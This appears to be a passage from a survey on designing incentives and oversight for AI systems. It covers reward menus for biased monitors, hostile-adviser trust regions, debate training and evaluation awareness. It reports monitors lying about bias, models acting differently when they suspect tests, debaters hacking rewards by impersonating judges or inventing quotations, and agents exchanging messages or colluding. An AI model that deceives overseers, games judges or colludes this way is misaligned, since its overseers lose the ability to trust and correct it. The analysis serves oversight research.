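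The ranking also depends on the monitor's bias. If *p* is 5%, the human should let the monitor choose rewards when its bias is below about 0.058, let it choose permission sets when the bias is between about 0.058 and 0.083, and give it only approval power above that. Each broader power includes all the options of the narrower one, so the monitor never does worse with more authority. Its own preference therefore doesn't show which power is best for the human.

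Bergemann and colleagues compare these arrangements to existing practice. Approval resembles schemes in which a trusted monitor either uses an untrusted model's output or falls back on a safe one, and permission sets resemble limits on an agent's tool calls. For rewards, they cite a 2026 experiment by Kenton and others in which a second model criticized the acting model before an AI judge set its training reward. This reduced reward hacking, where a model earns reward without doing what its designers intended.

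### A menu of reward schedules

The human can do better by writing a menu of reward schedules herself and letting the monitor pick one. Proposition 10 gives a menu that leads to her ideal action for every monitor whose bias is within a known bound. There is one schedule for each bias *b̂* that the actor might have, so choosing a schedule amounts to reporting the actor's bias. The schedule for *b̂* pays the actor

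- −2*b̂a* for an action *a* between 0 and 1,
- (*ā* − 1)² − 2*āb̂* for the high extreme action *ā*,
- (*ā* − 1)² − 2(1 − *ā*)*b̂* for the low extreme action 1 − *ā*,

and rules out all other actions with an infinite penalty. The same number *ā*, which is larger than 1, appears in every schedule.

The linear part cancels the reported bias *b̂*, so an actor with bias *b* behaves as if its bias were *b* − *b̂* and chooses *θ* when the report is honest. But with the linear part alone, a monitor with bias 0.1 would report an actor's bias of 0.3 as 0.2, because the actor would then keep a bias of 0.1, the same as the monitor's.

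The extreme actions deter this. Compared with the action 1, the high extreme action gives the actor an extra

2(*ā* − 1)(*θ* + *b* − *b̂* − 1).

This is positive only if the actor's remaining bias takes its ideal action above 1. That never happens after an honest report, but it happens in the highest states after an understatement, and the actor then jumps to *ā*. The low extreme action works the same way after an overstatement, when the actor's ideal action falls below 0 in the lowest states.

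In the paper's illustration of the menu, *ā* is 1.8, so the low extreme action is −0.8. Suppose the monitor's bias is 0.1. If it reports honestly, its loss is 0.01. If it understates the actor's bias by 0.1, it gets its own ideal action in the 90% of cases where the state is below 0.9, but in the other 10% the actor chooses 1.8. This raises the monitor's expected loss to about 0.056, so it prefers to be honest.

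Smaller lies also leave the monitor worse off. If it understates by a small amount *δ*, it gains about 0.2*δ* from the ordinary states but loses about 0.48*δ* from the share *δ* of states that now lead to 1.8. In general, the extreme action *ā* must exceed 1 + *w̄* + √(*w̄*² + 2*w̄*), where *w̄* is the largest bias the monitor might have. An extreme action of 1.8 is enough for any bias up to about 0.178.

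The human needs to know only a bound on the monitor's bias. The actor doesn't need to know anything about the monitor, because it sees the schedule and the state before it acts. The monitor must expect the actor to follow its rewards, but the actor's beliefs about the monitor don't affect what the monitor should report. The first round of deletion leaves the actor only its best response to each schedule, and the second leaves the monitor only an honest report. This rules out the kind of bad equilibrium that arose in peer scoring.

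### What does the monitor have to expect?

The second round of deletion depends on the monitor's beliefs about the state. The proof of Proposition 10 assumes that the monitor considers every state between 0 and 1 equally likely and expects the actor to respond perfectly to its rewards. The paper does not test these assumptions, so the calculations below are illustrations of such tests, not published results. They use an extreme action of 1.8, a monitor with a bias of 0.1 and, unless noted otherwise, a menu with schedules for all biases in some range.

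Suppose the monitor is sure that the state lies between 0.4 and 0.6. If it understates the actor's bias by 0.1, it expects actions between 0.5 and 0.7, with no risk of an extreme action. It therefore lies, because it expects a loss of 0 if it does and 0.01 if it reports honestly. If the state is actually uniformly distributed, the human's expected loss is about 0.081, barely less than the 0.083 she would expect without the actor.

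Such a belief is plausible, because a monitor that infers the actor's bias from the actor's reasoning may also learn something about the task, and so about the state. The general framework assumes that no agent rules out a state the designer considers possible, which excludes complete certainty. But a monitor that is 99% sure the state is between 0.4 and 0.6, and otherwise considers all states equally likely, would also lie.

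To keep this monitor from misreporting by even a tiny amount, it must believe that states near 1 are at least 42% as likely as they would be under a uniform distribution (0.2 divided by 0.48). The human may be able to enforce this belief restriction by mixing in test cases whose states she draws uniformly, and making them at least 42% of all cases. If the monitor knows this share and cannot tell which cases are tests, it has no reason to lie, whatever it believes about the other cases. The same share also removes the incentive to overstate for a monitor with a bias of −0.1.

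The monitor's confidence that the actor will respond to rewards matters just as much. Suppose the monitor thinks the actor will take a rewarded extreme action only some of the time and otherwise choose the nearest ordinary one. If the state is uniformly distributed, the monitor gains from lying slightly when it puts the chance of the extreme action below 42%. This doubt could be reasonable. Honest reports never make an extreme action worthwhile, so an actor trained only with honest monitors would never have gained anything by taking one.

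The result also depends on the monitor's loss being the square of the distance from its ideal action, which makes extreme actions disproportionately bad. If the loss were the distance itself, it would be 0.1 when the monitor reported honestly but only 0.075 on average when it understated by 0.1, even with a uniform state. Keeping the monitor honest would then require *ā* to exceed 2.2.

The extreme states need not be as likely if the actions are more extreme. If *ā* is 3, states near 1 need to be only about 6% as likely as under a uniform distribution. However, no choice of *ā* deters a monitor that is certain the extreme states will not occur.

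### The cost of an honest mistake

With this menu, the human loses as much from the monitor's mistakes as from its lies. If the monitor honestly misjudges the actor's bias by 0.1, she again loses about 0.081, and if it is off by 0.05, she loses about 0.036. Without the extreme actions, she would lose only 0.01 and 0.0025 from the same mistakes. Her losses are larger when the menu includes a more extreme action. With *ā* = 3, she loses about 0.43 from an error of 0.1, five times what she would lose by not using the actor at all.

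She may therefore do better to accept the monitor's bias. If the monitor chooses rewards freely, her loss from a bias of 0.1 is 0.01, and occasional errors add little. Suppose its diagnosis is sometimes off by 0.1, equally often in either direction, and it reports that diagnosis truthfully. The menu is then worse for her than free choice if errors occur in more than about one case in seven. If she can bound the monitor's bias more tightly, she can use milder extremes. A bound of 0.1 allows *ā* = 1.56, which reduces her loss from an error of 0.1 to about 0.046.

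In some cases the human needs no extreme actions. With linear schedules alone, the monitor's loss is the squared distance between its own bias and the bias it leaves in the actor, whatever the state. A monitor with a bias of 0.1 therefore gains only by understating the actor's bias by less than 0.2. If the actor's bias can only be 0 or 0.3, the human can offer only the two linear schedules for those values, and the monitor will choose the right one whatever it believes about the state. She then needs no test cases, but she must be sure that the actor's bias takes one of a few well-separated values.

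A monitor that wants to harm the human would exploit the full menu. It could report a bias of 0 for an actor whose bias is 0.3. The actor would then take the extreme action in 30% of cases, and the human's expected loss would be about 0.34. If a hostile monitor always did this much damage and an honest one did none, the human would be better off without the actor once the chance of a hostile monitor exceeded 25%. With the same actor, a hostile monitor with only the power to approve could cause her a loss of at most 0.09.

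### Advice that may be hostile

*Robust Trust* (Dworczak and Smolin, 2026) starts from this possibility. A decision-maker receives a report from an AI adviser that is truthful with a known probability *α* and may otherwise send anything. She chooses the rule that gives her the highest expected payoff if a misaligned adviser sends whatever is worst for her. The guarantee holds whatever a misaligned adviser wants or believes, but the decision-maker must know *α* and what information the adviser has.

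The best rule always uses a "trust region". If the adviser's reported belief falls inside it, she takes the report at face value and combines it with her own evidence. If the report falls outside, she acts as if the adviser had reported a particular belief on the edge of the region.

One of their examples is a doctor who decides whether to order further tests. The patient is equally likely to be sick or healthy, and the doctor and the AI have independent evidence of equal quality. The two possible mistakes are equally costly. If *α* is at most 1/2, the doctor should ignore the AI. Above that, the lower edge of the trust region is

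(√((1 − *α*)(1 + 2*α*)) − (1 − *α*)) / (2*α*),

and the upper edge is 1 minus this.

| Chance that the AI is aligned | Reported probabilities of illness that the doctor takes at face value |
|---|---|
| 75% | 36% to 64% |
| 90% | 24% to 76% |
| 99% | 8% to 92% |

If the adviser has a 90% chance of being aligned, the doctor should treat a reported 99% chance of illness as if it were 76%. She then orders tests unless her own evidence alone puts the chance of illness below 24%. She should trust very confident reports less because a truthful adviser seldom has reason to make them, while a hostile one would make them often if they worked.

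Such caution can make advice worthless. Dworczak and Smolin find that a decision-maker with only two actions and no evidence of her own should generally trust either every report or none. Suppose acting on a perfectly truthful adviser's favourable reports would gain her 3 on average, and not acting after unfavourable ones would save her 1. The adviser is then useful only if it is aligned with probability above 3/4, the larger amount divided by the total. With many possible states and more actions to choose from, the minimum probability of alignment can be as low as one divided by the number of states.

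A trust region protects against a hostile adviser by limiting how far any report can move the decision. The menu of reward schedules instead lets a false report move the action a long way, which deters a monitor with a small bias from making one. A human who is unsure which kind of monitor she has cannot fully protect herself against both.

### Limits on quantity and information

A designer can limit what an AI can do instead of interpreting its reports. *Friend or Foe* (Fudenberg and Liang, 2026) considers an AI that is either fully aligned or fully hostile and chooses which members of a group receive a treatment. The designer knows only how often the treatment helps in each group. She fixes the share of people the AI must treat, which she can check afterwards, and limits how much the AI's data can reveal about who would benefit.

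Limiting the treatment rate alone does not improve the trade-off between best-case gain and worst-case loss. If the AI's data are unrestricted, each unit of gain adds a unit of loss. Suppose the treatment helps 4/9 of a group, each success counts as 1, each failure counts as −1, and the designer gives the worst case a weight of 5/8. If the AI treats 4/9 of the group, an aligned AI helps everyone it treats and a hostile one helps no one. The weighted payoff is −1/9, which is worse than the 0 from treating no one.

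She can make the AI worth using by restricting its data so that it cannot identify anyone with less than a one-third chance of benefiting. She then has it treat one person in six. An aligned AI still picks only people who benefit, for a payoff of 1/6. If the AI is hostile, a third of the people it picks benefit, for a payoff of −1/18. The weighted payoff is now 1/36.

Fudenberg and Liang show that the best restrictions on data are lopsided. If a treatment is unlikely to help, the AI may have data that identify the people the treatment would help, but the designer may restrict data that identify those it would harm. If the treatment is likely to help, the reverse holds. A cautious designer should use the AI only in groups where the arguments for and against treatment are nearly balanced, since her own default choice is least reliable there.

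These limits work whatever the AI believes, because the designer already assumes the worst about its choices. Unlike the reward menu, though, they don't give a misaligned AI a reason to behave well. Fudenberg and Liang leave to future work the cases where the AI is only partly aligned, like the monitor with a small bias, and where the designer could learn from repeated decisions whether the AI is aligned.

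### Monitoring over time

*Dynamic Mechanism and Information Design in AI-Agent Environments* (Tian, 2026) extends the framework of Bergemann, Koh and Morris to agents that act repeatedly and whose preferences and abilities may change. The designer can reward good behaviour with more permissions later. Better monitoring can only add to her options, but she may do better not to disclose everything the monitor finds, because disclosed evidence changes how an agent is treated later and therefore its reasons to report honestly and act well now.

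Tian also points out that peer scoring can fail to deter small lies when types vary continuously. A slightly false report can bring a gain proportional to the size of the lie, while a smooth quadratic score imposes a penalty proportional only to its square, so the gain exceeds the penalty when the lie is small enough. The reward menu avoids this problem because the probability of an extreme action rises in proportion to the lie.

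If the human and the monitor interact repeatedly, the threat of losing future authority might replace extreme actions. The human would not have to reward actions she never wants, and she could respond less harshly to a single mistaken diagnosis. But the monitor would have to believe that later evidence will expose a lie and that it will lose authority as a result. Tian assumes that the designer commits to her rules in advance, and that her beliefs about the state may differ from the agent's. The incentives still depend on what the agent expects, so the human would need to know more about the monitor's beliefs than its view of the current state.

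## Do AI systems reason or learn as the theory requires?

The reward menu for a weak monitor relied on two rounds of deletion, but some mechanisms need many more. In the public-good game with three agents and *γ* = 0.4, an agent can reason ten rounds ahead and still misreport by 0.1. AI systems could arrive at the actions that survive deletion by reasoning about one another, or training could steer them towards those actions even if they never consider anyone else's incentives.

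### How many steps can language models reason?

*Level-k Distinguishable Mechanisms for Evaluating Bounded Rationality in LLMs* (Zhang and Sarkar, 2026) tested Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.6 27B, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and DeepSeek v4 Pro. Earlier tests mostly used well-known games that may be in a model's training data, and in some of those games different depths of reasoning lead to the same action. Zhang and Sarkar built one new game and adapted three others so that each depth, up to nine or ten steps, leads to a different action.

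In one of the games, two players each ask for an amount between 50 and 70 and receive it. A player gets 24 extra for asking for exactly 2 less than the other, or 8 extra for exactly 1 less. A level-0 player asks for 70, a level-1 player undercuts that with 68, and so on down to 50 at level 10. Deletion would not reduce this game to a single request, because each even request is a best reply to another (70 is the best reply to 50). The game instead measures whether a model can reason to the depth needed against a particular opponent.

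When the instructions described the opponent's level, three of the models chose exactly the right action in 71% to 93% of trials, depending on the model and the game. Sonnet 4.6 did so in only 41% to 54% of trials, but it was within one level of the right action at least 91% of the time. When the target was above level 4, it tended to stop one step short, although the steps it took were correct.

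The models did worse when they had to infer the opponent's level from 30 of its past moves. Even with the least noisy records, accuracy ranged from 80% or more in the game above to under 3% in a bargaining game. Some of the choices counted as errors may have been sensible. Zhang and Sarkar counted 50 as the right request against a level-9 opponent, which aims for 52, but the models asked for 70 in 64 of 80 trials. Under the formula that generated the records, such an opponent asks for 52 at most about three-quarters of the time. A request of 50 would therefore earn about 68 or less on average, so 70 was the better choice.

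Models were more accurate in trials where their written reasoning mentioned what the opponent expected of them. DeepSeek's reasoning mentioned this in 66% of trials, and its answers were right in 21% of those, compared with 10% of the rest. Sonnet's mentioned it in only 6% of trials, and its answers were right in 40% of those, compared with 19% of the rest. These are correlations, and models may describe the opponent's expectations more often in easier trials.

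### Do models adjust to their opponents?

Kim (2025), in *LLMs Position Themselves as More Rational Than Humans*, ran 4,200 trials of a well-known guessing game with 28 models. Each player guesses a number from 0 to 100, and the guess closest to two-thirds of the average wins. Since the average cannot exceed 100, guesses above 67 make no sense. If nobody guesses above 67, guesses above 44 make no sense either, and repeating this reasoning rules out every guess except 0.

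The prompts described the other players as humans, as other AI models or as "AI models like you". For 21 of the models, the typical guess was about 20 against humans and 0 against either kind of AI. A guess of 20 is between two and three steps from an average of 50. The other seven models, mostly older or smaller ones, either didn't clearly adjust their guesses or adjusted them erratically.

Kim interprets the adjustment as self-awareness. The data show only that the models respond to a description of their opponents, and the models may have learned from published discussions of the game that sophisticated players guess 0. Some models also overestimated their peers' sophistication. The 21 models' guesses against other AIs averaged 5.4, so the target in a group of them would have been about 3.6. Overestimating peers' rationality matters more to an overseer than a limit on reasoning, because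 a system that does so may still reason correctly from that belief.

An initial description may also influence a model more than later events do. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) hypothesizes that a model's level of reasoning depends mainly on the type of game and then stays the same through repeated play. Neither Kim nor Zhang and Sarkar included a judge, so their results don't show whether a debater would argue differently before a judge it believed to be careless.

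### Do models act on what they believe?

Rationalizability requires an agent to choose a best reply to its beliefs, however strange those beliefs are. A small model can fail this even in simple games. In *Equilibrium Residuals Expose Three Regimes of Matrix-Game Strategic Reasoning in Language Models*, Nie, Luo and colleagues (2026) gave the 9-billion-parameter model Qwen3.5-9B payoff tables for zero-sum games without names or stories. The model had perfect accuracy on textbook games, but on the anonymous ones, at least one of its four attempts came close to an equilibrium in 34% of games with two actions per player, 18% with three and 2% with five. Showing it three solved examples lowered the 34% to 10%.

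Finding an equilibrium is harder than avoiding dominated actions, but one of their experiments comes closer to testing iterated deletion. They expanded games with three actions per player to twelve, adding only actions that iterated deletion would remove. After training on solved games with two or three actions, the model succeeded on 95% of these padded games but only 7% of genuine games with twelve actions. It could evidently disregard actions that deletion removes, but it may have recognized them as unattractive without working through the rounds of deletion. The model is also small, so the result provides little evidence about what the strongest models can do.

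*Why Do LLMs Struggle in Strategic Play?* (Sobotka, Karabag and Topcu, 2026) looks for beliefs inside Llama 3.1 70B, Qwen3 32B and gpt-oss 20B. The models played matrix games, a version of poker and a hidden-identity word game. For each game, the researchers trained simple predictors to infer hidden facts, such as an opponent's strategy or card, from the model's internal activity. In four of five tests, these predictions were more accurate than the model's answers when asked. Acting optimally on these predictions would have raised payoffs in about 95% of games.

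The models may be better maximizers than this suggests, because the readings are a generous measure of belief. A predictor can extract information that a model holds but never uses. The models may also have needed room to reason, since the prompt for the matrix games allowed only a single letter as an answer. Zhang and Sarkar let their models reason in writing, and when the instructions described the opponent, the models' actions almost always matched their stated beliefs. But writing beliefs down is not a complete remedy, since Sobotka and colleagues found that adding the decoded beliefs to the prompt did not consistently improve payoffs.

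The gap between stated and internal beliefs is a problem for belief restrictions. An overseer who adjusts payments to the systems' average expectation has to measure that expectation. If she asks the systems for it, their answers may differ from whatever determines their reports.

### Beliefs about being in a test

The overseer of a weak monitor could keep it honest by making at least 42% of cases tests, provided that the monitor couldn't tell which ones they were. Suppose instead that 60% of cases are tests, the monitor expects extreme states only in tests, and it has a clue about which cases are real that is right 80% of the time. When the clue points to a real case, the monitor puts the chance of a test at 27%, so it gains by lying. Tests would have to make up about 74% of cases to keep it honest. (This is an illustration based on the earlier example.)

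Language models do form such beliefs. The newest figures concern Claude Mythos Preview, a 2026 model from the developer Anthropic. According to *Evaluation Awareness*, a summary of Anthropic's report on the model, internal signals suggested that it suspected a test in about 29% of transcripts from the main behavioural test suite. In a separate breakdown by turn, 83.0% of turns showed no awareness and 9.4% showed unclear signs. Awareness was visible only in internal signals in 6.5% of turns, only in the text in 0.8%, and in both in 0.3%. Someone reading only the text would therefore have missed the awareness in about 86% of the turns with clear signs.

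Earlier figures suggest that training contributes to models' awareness of being tested. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem* (Hobbhahn, 2025) reported a rise from 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 to 20.6% for experimental models trained with reinforcement learning, which adjusts a model to earn more reward. Some models searched for files with names like "grader.py". According to *where we are on evaluation awareness*, Claude Sonnet 4.5's stated awareness on one set of artificial tests rose from 20% to 80% during the later stages of training. Those tests closely resembled ones Anthropic had used in training. The studies use different tests and measures, so their percentages do not form a single trend.

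Rates of evaluation awareness also depend on the tests. *Toward Dealing with Unverbalized Eval Awareness* found that most of the open-weight models it surveyed almost never said they were being tested, and traced awareness to whether the task was plausible rather than how realistic the scenario was.

Whether awareness changes behaviour is less certain. Hobbhahn described experiments in which suppressing signs of awareness increased misaligned behaviour, but said that questions about causality remained. *Verbalized vs Behavioral Eval-Awareness in Frontier and Frontier-Adjacent Reasoning Models* (Jonnalagadda, 2026) cites a study by Knecht, Florin and Hagendorff in which adding or removing sentences about testing in a model's reasoning had little effect on what it did.

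These findings may be compatible if the sentences do not drive the behaviour. Montoya, Haskins and Adams, in *Towards Measuring and Detecting Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*, trained models to add a certain kind of annotation to code more often in apparent tests. When they removed every detectable mention of testing from the main model's reasoning, the model still used the annotations 7 percentage points more often in tests. In a smaller model, the difference was 65 points. An overseer who checks only the text could therefore conclude that the system cannot tell her tests from real cases, even though it treats them differently.

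### Can training take the place of reasoning?

In 1991, the economic theorists Paul Milgrom and John Roberts called learning adaptive if, after enough time, an agent uses only strategies close to best replies to some probability distribution over the others' recent play. In a finite game, adaptive learners end up playing only strategies that survive iterated deletion of dominated strategies.

The proof follows the rounds of deletion. A strictly dominated strategy is not close to a best reply to any distribution, so every agent eventually drops it. Once the recent past contains no dominated strategies, a strategy that was worthwhile only against them is no longer close to a best reply to anything the agent has recently seen, so the agent drops it too. This continues until no more strategies can be deleted. Agents do not need to know one another's payoffs or believe that anyone is rational.

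In the game between the answerer and the checker, the 25% audit makes this happen in two stages. The answerer learns that lying lowers its payoff, and once it has stopped lying, the checker learns that challenging lowers its payoff too. Without the audit, the theorem guarantees nothing, because all four actions survive deletion. The two systems could cycle, with more lies leading to more challenges, which lead to fewer lies, then fewer challenges, and then more lies again.

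*When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that an agent that observes only its own rewards can discover the first round of deletion from data but cannot discover the second without reasoning about the other agent's incentives. This holds while the other agent's behaviour stays the same. Milgrom and Roberts's learners can discover the second round without such reasoning because the other agents are also learning, which changes the data.

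Learning may still require many mistakes. With the audit and no challenges, a lie earns 0.2 three-quarters of the time and −0.8 otherwise. The average is −0.05, but individual results vary so much that the answerer would have to tell about 300 lies before the average was two standard errors below zero. A larger audit would speed up learning and make honesty more attractive.

### Two kinds of regret

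Computer scientists usually measure learning by regret, which is how much more an agent could have earned with hindsight. Let *aₜ* be its action in round *t* and *sₜ* what the others did. Its external regret after *T* rounds compares its record with the best single action *b*:

max over *b* of Σₜ [*u*(*b*, *sₜ*) − *u*(*aₜ*, *sₜ*)].

Swap regret makes a separate comparison for each action *a* that the agent used:

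Σₐ max over *b* of Σ [*u*(*b*, *sₜ*) − *u*(*a*, *sₜ*)],

where the inner sum covers the rounds in which it chose *a*. An algorithm has "no regret" of either kind if the regret divided by *T* shrinks to zero.

An agent without external regret can keep using a dominated action. Suppose good and bad answers alternate, and a reviewer has learned the pattern. It earns 1 for approving a good answer or rejecting a bad one, and nothing for the wrong verdict. It can also reject an answer and attach a useless report, which always earns 0.4 less than a plain rejection. If it gives the right verdict every time but attaches the report to every rejection, it earns 0.8 on average. Always approving or always rejecting would have earned 0.5, so the reviewer has no external regret, although it chooses a dominated action half the time.

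It does have swap regret, since replacing each useless report with a plain rejection would gain 0.2 per round. More generally, if an action is worse than some alternative by at least Δ in every case, each use of it adds at least Δ to swap regret. An agent whose average swap regret goes to zero must therefore use the action in a share of rounds that also goes to zero. Once every agent does so, the same argument applies to the next round of deletion.

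Learning algorithms that eventually stop playing dominated actions can take a very long time to do so. Wu, Xu and Yao (2021) studied agents that see only noisy payoffs from the actions they take. They proved that a large family of standard no-external-regret algorithms can need exponentially many rounds to eliminate all iteratively dominated actions, and that no-swap-regret algorithms can be just as slow.

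Suppose an action earns 1 more per round than another while an opponent is making a mistake, and 1 less per round after the opponent stops. An agent that relies on total past rewards needs as long to reverse its preference as it took to form it. If this happens at every stage, the total time doubles with each stage, and 21 stages take about a million times as long as the first. Wu and colleagues avoided this problem with an algorithm that gives old rewards less and less weight. If all agents use it, the number of rounds needed grows only polynomially. Wang, Kong, Bai and Jin (2022) then developed faster algorithms that also find equilibria consisting of rationalizable actions. The number of samples these algorithms need grows polynomially even in the number of players.

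These algorithms keep a separate probability for each action, unlike a large neural network. What a network learns can depend as much on the details of its training as on the game. Nie and colleagues proved that one form of self-play for language models teaches no strategy. It scores each output twice, once as each player in a zero-sum game, and pools the two scores. An output that scores 0.4 in one role scores −0.4 in the other, so the two adjustments to the model cancel.

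### Training systems against one another

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing Truthful Language Models via Peer Elicitation Games*, use several language models to judge whether another model's answers are correct. Each judge's reward depends only on how its verdicts relate to the other judges' verdicts. For every pair of judges, the designer splits the tasks into two batches. To score each batch, she multiplies the number of answers both judges call correct by the number both call incorrect, then subtracts the number only the first calls correct times the number only the second calls correct. The reward is the product of the two batch scores.

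Suppose two judges agree on "correct" four times and on "incorrect" four times, and disagree once in each direction. The batch score is 4 × 4 − 1 × 1 = 15, and multiplying the scores of two such batches gives each judge 225. A judge that always answers "correct" scores 0 whatever the other does, whereas the original peer prediction scheme rewarded this kind of lazy agreement.

Chen and colleagues prove that honesty is a dominant strategy under mild assumptions, but honesty is not strictly better than every lie. If a judge reverses all its verdicts, both batch scores become −15 and their product is still 225, so reversed reports survive deletion. The learning procedure keeps each judge close to a reference policy, for example a truthful one, so its convergence to honesty depends on where the judges start. The convergence theorem covers judges that learn together, but not a judge that later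 faces different peers. On benchmarks of factual questions, the method improved accuracy by over 10% compared with existing methods.

In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction*, Agarwal, Lin and colleagues (2026) train a solver and an auditor whose game closely resembles the one between the answerer and the checker. With the same payoffs, their formulas give the same equilibrium, but the paper shows that learning does not generally settle at that equilibrium.

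They therefore let a controller choose new rewards during training, to keep the two systems close to honest answers and few audits. With the 7-billion-parameter model Qwen2.5-7B, this reduced hallucinations in programming tasks by 52% compared with their best baselines. On a separate programming benchmark, it reduced them by 32% compared with fixed rewards. The second result is evidence that the improvement transfers to new tasks, but not that it transfers to a new auditor. Since the good behaviour is not an equilibrium, it could disappear if the systems kept learning after the controller stopped adjusting the rewards.

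The largest of these experiments concerns debate. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, trained a model of the Gemini 2.5 Flash class on competition mathematics. As Alice, the model proposed a solution, and as Bob, it criticized that solution. A weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, then voted eight times on whether Alice's answer was correct. Alice's reward was the share of favourable votes, and Bob's was the rest. The researchers used the true answers only to measure the results.

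Without Bob, Alice learned to fool the judge. By 30% of the way through training, about 90% of its solutions contained text that impersonated the judge or Bob, and accuracy fell as reward rose. With Bob, accuracy peaked at 74.7% and, more importantly, stayed near that level. The peak was 72.6% without Bob and 77.3% when training used the true answers. The result supports the idea that training can supply some of what deletion requires, since the critic's incentives changed what Alice learned without anyone specifying either side's beliefs.

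But Bob also learned to exploit the judge. When its criticism had no length limit, Bob soon won almost every debate by being verbose. The researchers capped the criticism at 50 to 150 words, which may also have excluded useful arguments. When they weakened the judge, Bob invented quotations and errors. A rebuttal from Alice then helped the judge, and accuracy nearly matched what the stronger judge had achieved without a rebuttal.

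The experiments give little evidence about how the players would do with unfamiliar opponents or judges. To see whether the players were still improving, Kenton and colleagues matched each one against versions of the other from slightly earlier and later in the same run, within 5% of the training steps. They kept the judge fixed throughout training, and trained a new policy for the weaker judge. A debater that has learned what convinces one judge may perform poorly or behave badly in front of another. Prompting the players to mislead the judge had little effect on Alice's final accuracy, but the researchers did not test misalignment acquired through training.

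In a post that shares its title with the paper *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Brown-Cohen and Kenton explain that developers would deploy only Alice's first answer. This makes one kind of transfer unnecessary, because Alice would face no opponent about whom it could hold mistaken beliefs. It could still behave differently if it suspected that nobody was grading the answer.

Other experiments have been less encouraging. Guan and Hou (2026), in *When Debate Fails*, trained systems to play prover–estimator games, the setting of Brown-Cohen and colleagues' protocol. The systems exploited weaknesses in the estimator or settled into equilibria that conveyed no information. Guan and Hou conclude that incentives at an equilibrium do not reliably make it one that gradient-based training can find. This undermines the plan to judge a prover's training by its average reward, because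 that plan depends on a well-trained estimator.

*When does debate help a weak judge?* reports tests of several pairings of critics and judges on code and logic problems. Debate helped when the critic was better than the judge at recognizing correct answers, and when the judge responded to criticism by checking the work instead of taking the critic's word. An overseer would therefore have to test a new judge with the critic it will work with, and not rely on how well each performed with other partners.

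### When the systems do not act separately

The theorems assume that each agent chooses its own strategy to maximize its own payoff, but two systems that coordinate can avoid a penalty that would deter either of them alone. Brown-Cohen and Kenton say that debate gives an accurate signal only if both sides try as hard as they can to win, and that systems which are already misaligned could easily collude to fool the judge. They start with models that are not misaligned enough to collude and try to train them so that collusion is unattractive.

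The zero-sum reward discourages collusion because two debaters can't increase their total reward by cooperating. But they might both value something else, such as getting a false answer accepted. If Bob would win by exposing the flaw in Alice's answer, Bob stays quiet only if it values getting the answer accepted more than winning.

Developers cannot assume that systems act separately just because the rules require it. METR, which evaluates AI systems, reported in August 2026 that supposedly isolated agents had exchanged messages. Copies of a model might also coordinate without messages. In a prisoner's dilemma, each player does better by defecting whatever the other does, so deletion leaves only defection. But two copies that each expect the other to make the same choice may both cooperate, because each does better when both cooperate than when both defect. If cooperating means not reporting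 each other's mistakes, the overseer cannot rely on the copies to check each other.

An outside audit can deter a group as well as an individual. In the original game between the answerer and the checker, an unchallenged lie earns the pair a total of 0.2, more than any other combination. With the 25% audit, that total falls to −0.05 on average, so they would choose honesty even if they pooled their rewards. The checker's bounty must also stay below 0.9. Above that, the pair could profit by staging lies, with the answerer taking the 0.8 penalty so that the checker could collect the bounty.
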